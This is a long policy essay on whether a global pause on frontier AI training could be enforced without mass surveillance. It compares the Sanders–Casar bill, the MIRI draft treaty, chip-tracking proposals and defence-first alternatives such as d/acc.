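The reasons for the first part are mostly about incentives. Each country could gain economically and militarily by staying out of the pause, or by signing and continuing development in secret. If only some countries paused, less cautious researchers could move abroad, or stay at home and use foreign data centres over the internet. Companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a forbidden model. Enforcement would also get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

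Rebutting one of the two parts does not rebut the other. But they also weaken each other a little, because the less likely governments are to agree on a global pause, the less reason there is to fear the tyranny that enforcing it might bring.

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a 2023 commentary from the Brookings think tank, predicts weak enforcement. It responds to an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The commentary says the US government was "clearly not going to start engaging in prohibition-era-style raids" and did not have the staff or technology to check compliance across the country. Companies and universities would instead certify their own compliance, and officials would have no easy way even to list everyone who should certify.

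Brookings also argues that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. Uranium and centrifuges are hard to get and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have many legal uses. That argument is too pessimistic about the largest training runs, since Epoch AI finds the biggest data centres from satellite images and building permits. But a satellite image does not show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions, which most pause proposals allow, or training a forbidden model. An inspector would have to examine the work itself to find out.

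The two objections form a dilemma. A pause will fail if governments trust developers to report on themselves, because some will cheat, and it will become oppressive if governments check everyone who could break the rules. Critics cannot make both objections to the same policy, because a system of voluntary certificates is not a police state. The dilemma holds only if no intermediate policy, such as compulsory inspections of large computing sites, would be enough to enforce the pause. Whether inspections would be enough depends on how small a dangerous training run can become, and therefore on how long the pause lasts.

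### Hodak's reply to Hendrycks

The argument came up again at The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, where Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years and a "more blunt intervention" was now needed (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). He would exempt specialized systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for biology. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models and would spend the pause making them more reliable and secure.

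Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who now runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Hodak's claim is hard to defend as a description of the first years of Hendrycks's pause. Few organizations can afford the largest training runs, so governments could watch those organizations closely and leave everyone else alone. The claim becomes more plausible later, because Hendrycks wants the pause to be indefinite and training will probably keep getting cheaper.

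The exemption for existing models could speed this up. Barnett wrote about human researchers, but AI systems now do some of the research. Customers could buy access to an existing model and have it search for cheaper ways to train new ones. In November 2026 the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports.

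### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. They introduced it later that month, but it has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

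Besides the permanent ban, the bill contains a pause on advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause has no fixed end date, so it is the kind of open-ended restriction Barnett warned about, although Congress could shorten it by setting up the department quickly.

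The limit is one fiftieth of the largest known training run, but ten times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Barnett thinks could one day be enough for human-level AI. If he is right, developers could eventually build such a system without reaching the limit. The bill partly deals with this by also banning systems based on what they can do, however little compute went into them.

The bill proposes fairly narrow monitoring, targeted at AI systems and the companies that build them. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar say the new department would monitor "frontier AI systems at all stages of the lifecycle" for dangerous capabilities. It would also supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. After the pause, companies would submit plans before developing a model and would need approval before releasing it, according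 to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill's prohibitions cover many more people. Reason reports that it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, since its sponsors describe today's models as able to automate AI research and hack into computers.

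The bill comes closest to mass surveillance in its ban on possession. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so people may already have models with the listed traits on their own machines, or may soon. Police could treat this like other possession offences and act when they happened to find a copy. They would have to search everyone's computers only if the government decided it could not tolerate even a few hidden copies.

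Other critics object mainly to the ban's length and to the United States acting alone. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new AI agency and says a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But he thinks a permanent ban in the United States alone would guarantee that the country fell behind. He also warns that measuring AI capabilities is complicated, which would give authoritarians room to manipulate the rules. He would rather let developers build more powerful systems once they can show an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control them sufficiently. If Barnett is right that nobody will be able to show this for decades, Marcus's alternative would also become a very long pause.

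Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to pursue such an agreement. The prospects looked poor that week, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call reported. That supports the first half of Belrose's objection, at least for the near future.

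In November, Casar also proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a ban would be narrower, but it would apply to a research activity regardless of how much hardware it used, so it comes closer to the policing of research that Barnett fears.

### Five years compared with thirty

Barnett's rates make it possible to test how much depends on the length of the pause. Take a training run whose computing costs $500 million today, about the price of a leading model. Assume that computing prices halve every two and a half years, the middle of his range, and that better methods halve the compute needed every nine months. After *t* years, repeating the run would cost

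$500 million × 2^(−*t*/2.5) × 2^(−*t*/0.75).

The last factor drops out if the pause stops all research on better methods.

| Length of pause | Cost if only hardware improves | Cost if hardware and methods both improve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $125 million | $1.2 million |
| 10 years | $31 million | $3,000 |
| 30 years | $120,000 | Less than a cent |

The last figure is absurd, because no method can reduce the cost of training to nothing. Progress must slow down at some point, and the nine-month rate came from computer vision. The figures are also for repeating a training run that developers can already do. If a dangerous system needed ten times as much compute, hardware progress alone would take about eight more years to bring the cost down to the same levels.

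Barnett's hardware argument is weak for a five-year pause. A project that costs $125 million needs a lot of equipment, so governments could look for it at large computing sites without inspecting home computers. They could also concentrate on the few countries able to host such a project, so Barnett's case for a world government is also weak over five years.

His argument about research is stronger. If researchers continued to improve their methods at the 2023 rate, the cost would fall to about $1.2 million within five years, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford. Even a short pause may therefore need some control over research, though it would not have to stop every new idea. If the pause halved the rate of algorithmic progress, the cost after five years would be about $12 million. Restricting research at the leading laboratories might slow progress that much without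 anyone reading private messages, if those laboratories account for much of the progress.

To hold AI at a constant level of capability, regulators would also have to halve any limit on compute every nine months. Starting from the bill's 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would fall to about 10²³ after five years and 10²¹ after ten. One of today's gaming cards would need around 16 years to complete a 10²³ FLOP run, but only about two months for a 10²¹ FLOP run. At that point a rule written for data centres would apply to ordinary households. Brookings raised a similar problem in 2023, asking whether a moratorium would also cover research that makes powerful AI possible with less training.

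Over a thirty-year pause, cheaper hardware alone would bring the price down to $120,000, even if nobody found a better method, and a great many people could pay that. Governments would then have to slow chip progress, restrict who could own powerful chips, or monitor a large part of the population. Barnett's conclusion is plausible for a pause this long if the first two options fail.

Some current proposals fall in between. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a newsletter from July 2026, discusses AI 2040, a plan in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its writer considers the plan absurd, though not mainly because of the technology. After fourteen years of hardware progress alone, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $10 million. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),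 a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades", long enough for Barnett's argument to apply in full.

His conclusion applies to a five-year pause unless the pause ends after five years, and neither Hendrycks's proposal nor the Sanders–Casar bill sets an end date.

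## The reply of pause advocates: monitor chips and researchers, not everyone

Pause advocates reply that governments can enforce a ban by tracking computer chips, without watching the general public. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out that AI chips, unlike software, are scarce, expensive and easy to count. He compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium.

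Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. These companies form a choke point, although China is building its own supply chain.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed plan for using this choke point, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues. They believe it would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist.

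### What the MIRI draft would control

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body under them would coordinate the inspections.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit all its code and training data for review and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to retrain an existing model. Many existing models are already public, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but Scher and his colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications.

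The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar bill and equals Barnett's figure for human-level AI. Scher and his colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Running at realistic speeds, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would find it hard to complete a banned run.

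Governments would also have to find the chips that people already own. The treaty text gives them 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows about two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them, remotely if necessary. Inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Officials would track new chips from the factory until they were installed at a monitored site.

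| Group | What officials would check |
|---|---|
| Chip makers and dealers | Where each new AI chip goes |
| Owners of more than 16 H100s | Where the chips are and what kind of work they do |
| Developers planning a run above 10²² FLOP | Their code, data and training methods |
| Researchers in or near forbidden fields | Their jobs and projects |
| People who build and maintain data centres | What they know about undeclared sites |
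| Buyers of a few AI chips | Sales records, for signs that someone is assembling a larger cluster |
| Users of existing AI models | Nothing, while the models can do little AI research |
| Owners of ordinary computers and phones | Nothing routinely |

The last row has one possible exception. The appendix suggests bundling location tracking with security updates for AI chips, and the draft's definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors. Unless governments wrote an exemption, the tracking could apply to people who own a single gaming card.

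"Surveillance state" is the wrong description for most of these chip controls. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes this point in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. He is discussing a paper by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recommends, among other things, tighter controls on who can obtain AI chips. He says a small minority calls such ordinary enforcement a global totalitarian surveillance state, and he dismisses this as "Obvious Nonsense" because many industries already operate under similar rules. His reply applies equally well to a register of data centres. But he was defending export controls, and restricting research, as the MIRI draft also does, is much less ordinary.

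### How well inspectors could find hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine the limits of hardware controls. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

Pause advocates expect that governments could monitor known sites and track new chips with today's technology. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is doing, they can cut its power. If officials lose track of new chips, they can halt production, because only a handful of factories make them. Finding hidden chips is harder, especially when the forbidden cluster is small.

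Satellites can reliably detect a site with about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. That threshold comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive features on the outside. They draw about 100 kilowatts, like millions of ordinary businesses, so a search through electricity records would mostly turn up innocent firms.

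This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft. By its own figures, 100 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about four months, so a cluster that nobody could recognize from the street could break the treaty's main limit. For clusters of this size, Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, informants, sting operations and black-market monitoring. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

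Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's records to estimate how many AI chips might be missing. The records cover 20.2 million chips and show which companies own 15.7 million of them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, which might leave about a million unaccounted for. If governments also tracked all new chips, they would need to do this search only once, when the treaty began.

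None of this requires watching the whole population. Detectives can start with a missing chip and work through the people who sold, shipped and installed it, as they do with other smuggled goods. Some clusters would probably escape detection, but with 2025 methods, a secret 10²⁴ FLOP training run would produce a model slightly weaker than that year's leading models. The danger is that better methods would let the same cluster train a much more capable model.

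Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialized AI chips. They say that further research must settle whether people could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement. Their announcement of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggests that enforcement may be possible as long as training runs stay large enough.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that chip controls will not work indefinitely if researchers keep finding better methods. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100 chips to one in about two and a half years. If the trend continued, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers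 and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

They agree with Barnett that a long pause cannot rely on hardware controls alone, although they support the ban and he opposes it.

They also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. A discovery of that size could make the treaty's limits too high before officials noticed. Some other approach to AI might need little computing from the start.

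The draft therefore restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across many small, scattered clusters, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

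The coalition's technical body would classify each restricted topic as controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Governments would have to ban anyone from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting prohibited research. Each country would need an agency to explain the rules, penalize violations and receive reports of forbidden discoveries made by accident. A footnote suggests that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

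Scher and his colleagues think these rules are enforceable because, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the work. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work in a banned field or who work close to one. They could also track where these researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects, and whistleblowers and their families could receive asylum abroad.

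### Does this move the surveillance from machines to people?

The proposal does shift some surveillance onto researchers, but as written it covers only a small group. Even 70,000 researchers are fewer than one in every 100,000 people in the world. Monitoring an occupation that small is targeted, even if the interviews are intrusive.

Monitoring of researchers is harder to avoid than a reactor inspection. A young programmer could avoid it by choosing another field, but someone who had already worked on a forbidden topic could not. Officials might keep checking that person's employment after a career change.

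The larger problem is that the next important idea might come from someone not on the list. Scher and colleagues say intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret effort, but they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviews with 70,000 specialists would not reveal what a talented student was doing at home. If a single such discovery would defeat the ban, officials would have to monitor a far larger group, including its private conversations, and Barnett's police state would become much more plausible.

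Chip controls reduce this risk, because many ideas are useless until someone has tested them on a lot of hardware. But a leaked idea is harder to contain than a hidden cluster, because inspectors can switch off any undeclared chips they find, while a training method posted online stays known to the thousands of people who have read it.

AI systems that do research raise another difficulty. When Scher and his colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much towards superintelligence. But they warned that if a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require more invasive measures. METR found that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, which suggests that this automation has begun.

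In that case, checking whether chips are training or running a model would not be enough. Someone would have to know what users were asking the model to do. AI companies already scan requests for signs of biological weapons work, and they could look for forbidden AI research in the same way. But this would cover every user, suspected or not, making it the part of the plan closest to mass surveillance, though limited to what people do with AI.

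No company can supervise open-weight models in this way, but the 16-chip limit would help with the largest ones. Even when compressed, Kimi K3 needs slightly more memory than 16 H100s have combined, so people who wanted to run it at full speed would generally have to use a monitored site. People could still run smaller models at home.

### Can a pause work without policing research?

Other advocates focus more on hardware. The campaign group PauseAI defines a pause as an international ban on creating superintelligent AI. Its *Building the Pause Button* argues that such a ban is feasible because building superintelligence takes a lot of resources. PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma also co-wrote a longer proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, with Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025).

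Their proposal combines limits built into chips, a worldwide register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and controls on production and exports. They compare it to income tax, where a government sets the rates, employers withhold the tax before paying their staff, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. Similarly, a treaty would set a limit on training, chips would block training beyond it, and inspectors would look for cheating. Some parts, especially the changes to chips, are not ready to use.

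Al Ramiah and her colleagues would lower the compute limit as AI methods improve. An expert panel would revise the limit when tests showed that a model had reached a given level of performance with less computing than before. This avoids tracking individual researchers, but the limit would eventually fall low enough to cover home computers.

Aguirre would build more of the enforcement into the chips. Many phones already have hardware that runs only approved operating systems and makes a stolen phone useless. He proposes AI chips that report their location, connect only to other chips on an approved list, and stop after a set amount of work unless they receive a new licence. Regulators could also limit how fast a model runs. A chip that cannot join a large cluster needs much less supervision, because officials don't need to know what its owner is doing.

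These controls have two drawbacks. Scher and colleagues expect sufficiently secure versions to take another two to five years to develop, and would use inspectors until then. Remote licensing would also give governments power over anyone who depends on the chips, even if no official read a user's data. If manufacturers put the same controls into consumer devices, that power would extend to nearly everyone.

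The proposals also set very different limits, as a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten shows.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Regulates computing sites above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

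Aguirre's ban would start at twice the size of the largest known training run. A high limit affects fewer people, but it leaves less room for error if methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which only two, both from MIRI, would monitor researchers' employment. Koopmanschap and Barten find no measures for detecting hidden sites in either Aguirre's plan or the one by Al Ramiah and her colleagues.

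A shorter pause would reduce the need to police research. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports efforts to slow AI when safety requires it, but doubts that a pause could last for decades. Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Barnett used, now works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Carlsmith starts from an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, because fewer people would work on AI and they would have fewer chips for experiments. It might also be faster, if AI did more of the research.

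He thinks a large coalition could use chip controls to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world. The coalition could tighten the limits as methods improved. Making sure that nobody anywhere was doing secret research would require surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself" and much worse than anything needed for chip controls.

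Carlsmith is more hopeful about research bans within one country, where a government that seriously enforced the law could deter most people. He mainly doubts whether rival states could verify each other's bans. The United States might be confident that China was not building new data centres but still be unable to rule out a small state laboratory working on better methods.

Carlsmith and the MIRI team therefore disagree mainly about how long a pause needs to last. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Scher and colleagues agree that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they fear it would not be enough. Governments may be able to rely mostly on chip controls if alignment takes a few years, but they will also need some way to restrain research if it takes decades.

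### The answer on authoritarianism

Scher and his colleagues admit that a government could abuse several parts of their plan, including the central chip sites and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They say a halt would give governments time to build institutions that could prevent this.

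Their comparison applies only if someone can control the superintelligence. The MIRI team thinks developers are not on track to achieve that, and that failure would probably lead to human extinction rather than dictatorship. Both outcomes are reasons for a ban, but the risk of extinction does not show that a ban is better for political freedom. The argument is also much weaker for readers who think superintelligence is far away or who expect many competing companies to have it.

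The MIRI team suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts some nuclear research. That makes the plan less of a departure from current practice, but the new powers could still be dangerous.

Carlsmith is less certain that a pause would reduce the concentration of power. It could help by giving societies time to prepare, but it could make matters worse if governments merged all AI development into one project, or if one country enforced the pause through military dominance. He worries less about national regulators. An AI regulator could approve models without controlling them, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. But no neutral body exists to do that job between rival states.

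The MIRI draft concentrates authority in two governments, one of them already authoritarian, although it does not create a single AI project. The United States and China would both receive all the inspection data, and either could block any decision. Their officials could interview researchers from other countries, although those researchers' own governments might be allowed to observe.

The draft also relies on force. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could start with sanctions and go on to sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The MIRI draft avoids the world government that Barnett predicted, but it explicitly allows attacks on countries that break the ban, whether or not they signed it.

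## The case for defence and openness over surveillance

Bostrom and the MIRI team want to keep dangerous technologies away from people who would misuse them. A third group would leave the technology widely available and put most of the effort into making attacks fail. Its members argue that as a technology gets cheaper, restrictions on it have to get harsher. Many also fear that a government strong enough to enforce those restrictions would be more dangerous than the people it watched.

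### Critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts most of Bostrom's framework but objects to its picture of invention as a blind draw from an urn. If invention worked that way, governments could only react to a dangerous technology after it appeared. Ćirković wants researchers to map the "tech tree", which shows which technologies lead to which, and to mark the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. A good car mechanic, he says, knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail, without knowing every part. He thinks expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations could give a similar picture of technology.

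One of his own examples casts some doubt on this. To warn against calling things impossible, he quotes Orville Wright's claim that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. But the claim also shows how badly a leading expert can misjudge the next few decades of his own field, and the map would depend on such forecasts being right.

A detailed map would also help attackers. Nielsen suggests that for some destructive recipes, knowing that they exist may be almost enough to find them. He adds that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several founders of the leading AI companies. The map would therefore have to stay secret, and Bostrom expects secrecy to fail. A rough map might still be useful, since a funding body can avoid a risky line of research without knowing exactly what it would produce.

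Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism. He suspects that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, for example, the physicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, mass surveillance could create more of the people it was meant to catch, and governments would then respond with more surveillance.

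This is plausible, but Ćirković's main illustration is a novel, and in the same novel an American billionaire joins the plot because of his environmental beliefs. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. The effect would also have to be enormous to cancel the benefit of surveillance. If the police stopped 99 of every 100 attackers, the number of willing attackers would have to grow a hundredfold for as many to get through as before. Ćirković concedes in a note that something like the High-tech Panopticon could prove necessary if humanity is unlucky.

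Nielsen criticises Bostrom's remedy more than the hypothesis itself. He rejects a popular argument against the hypothesis, that any easy way to destroy the world would already have been found by accident, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a set of molecules have arisen by chance, whereas someone who understands the chemistry can search for the dangerous ones. But he would consider ubiquitous surveillance only if the hypothesis were very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology were close. He suspects there are other solutions but doesn't say which is most promising. As Bostrom pointed out, a surveillance system takes years to build, so waiting until the technology is close may leave too little time.

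A bolder criticism is that faster progress would make the world safer. Most dangerous inventions may have an antidote, as germs have vaccines. If so, the world is vulnerable only from the invention of a weapon until its antidote arrives, and faster research shortens that period. Suppose the chance of a devastating attack is 10 per cent in each year of vulnerability. The total risk is 65 per cent if the antidote takes ten years, but 41 per cent if research moves twice as fast and it takes five.

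The benefit is smaller if an antidote takes time to install. With three years of installation in both cases, the risk falls only from 75 to 57 per cent. The argument also depends on every weapon having an antidote, which nobody can know about inventions that do not exist yet. It supports speeding up protective research, but only weakly supports speeding up everything else.

### How defence reduces the harm from an attack

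The best-known programme of this kind is "d/acc", from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The letters stand for decentralized, democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that favour the defender, provided they do not hand more power to a central authority. He cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an extreme example of central control. He objects that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. During the Covid pandemic, for instance, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

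Defence weakens the premise that prevention must stop nearly every attempt. If *A* people attempt an attack, each success kills *D* people, and a society could withstand *L* deaths, the police must stop at least this fraction of attempts:

1 − *L* / (*A* × *D*).

Suppose a society could withstand a million deaths and faced a thousand attempted attacks. If each successful attack killed 100 million people, the police would have to stop every one. If vaccines and other defences cut the deaths from each successful attack to 10,000, the police would only have to stop 90 per cent of them. A million deaths would still be terrible, but ordinary policing might be enough to keep the toll to that level.

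Buterin illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. A day after laboratories sequence the new virus, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine follow within weeks. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease disappears within two months.

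Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people take precautions that cut the infections they pass on by 60 per cent, the average falls to 0.96. Each round of infection is then slightly smaller than the last, and an attacker who infected 100 people would cause about 2,500 cases in total. Without any defences, the tenth round alone would contain almost six million cases.

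None of this requires identifying the attacker. It does involve a lot of monitoring, but the sensors detect germs in air and sewage. Buterin would protect the data with cryptography, because a record of who breathed infected air, and where, would reveal a good deal about people's movements.

When a developer fixes a software flaw and users install the update, any later attack that relies on that flaw fails on their machines. Copying helps the defender here, because one patch can protect millions of computers at almost no extra cost.

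The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan draw on the history of computer security in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). When self-copying programs called worms began spreading across the internet, developers improved browsers and operating systems, tested their software automatically and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years. Attackers can use them too, but defenders have an advantage because they can examine their own systems from the inside.

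Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, because many are poorly defended. A patch protects only those who install it, and a hospital may depend on equipment that is hard to update or switch off.

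### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, argues for defence on the grounds that a given AI capability needs less computing every year. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to the strategy paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which would keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips and guarding model weights. Toner distinguishes two aims. One is to control the most advanced AI at any given time, which takes huge computing clusters and is fairly easy to watch. The other is to stop people from getting a fixed capability, such as help with making smallpox in a garage, which gets harder as the computing needed falls.

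She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone who had enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects indefinite restrictions on AI misuse to become similarly invasive and to fail.

Toner thinks governments should act during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, stockpile protective equipment, fund vaccines that work against many germs, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. She supports delaying the open release of new capabilities to lengthen the buffer, as long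 as people use the extra time to prepare.

The buffer now looks very short, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the closed ones. A large software company can fix many flaws in that time. Defences against germs take longer. Scientists developed Covid vaccines at record speed, but it still took about eleven months to get from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorization of a fully tested vaccine. Refitting the ventilation of most public buildings would take much longer than that. Work on these defences therefore has to begin well before a model shows the dangerous capability, which makes forecasting as important as delay.

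Toner acknowledges that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive together. She also limits the strategy to misuse by people. She is much less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, which are the main worry of many pause advocates.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and reject nonproliferation altogether. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and they argue that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. If a thief steals a model's weights or someone finds a cheaper training method, a society that relied on keeping the technology scarce has little else to protect it. Concentrating AI in a few companies could also leave thousands of products with the same weakness, just as worms spread so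 widely in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Windows.

Their alternative is resilience, and they sort its measures into four groups:

1. protecting institutions such as the free press
2. building technical knowledge and expertise in government
3. setting up early warning systems and defences against known risks
4. encouraging competition and making powerful AI widely available, including as open models

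They think people with very different views of AI could support the first three. They concede that the fourth might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend it and say that governments should be ready to change course. However, nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so part of this policy would be irreversible. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several assumptions behind their view, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI systems that do not share human goals.

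Kapoor and Narayanan also challenge advocates of strong restrictions to say where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models or limit the movement of researchers between countries. The MIRI draft answers much of this by listing what it would forbid. Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a warning. The American government once restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. It eventually relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is weaker for a technology that could kill millions of people in a single use, because a government that relaxed its rules too early could not correct the mistake.

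Defence is also hard to fund. Nielsen points out that markets provide too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. A railway company that filtered the air in its stations would protect many people who never bought a ticket. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products do. In separate notes on Buterin's first essay about d/acc, Nielsen says that Buterin does not explain how markets would have to change. Buterin has since suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

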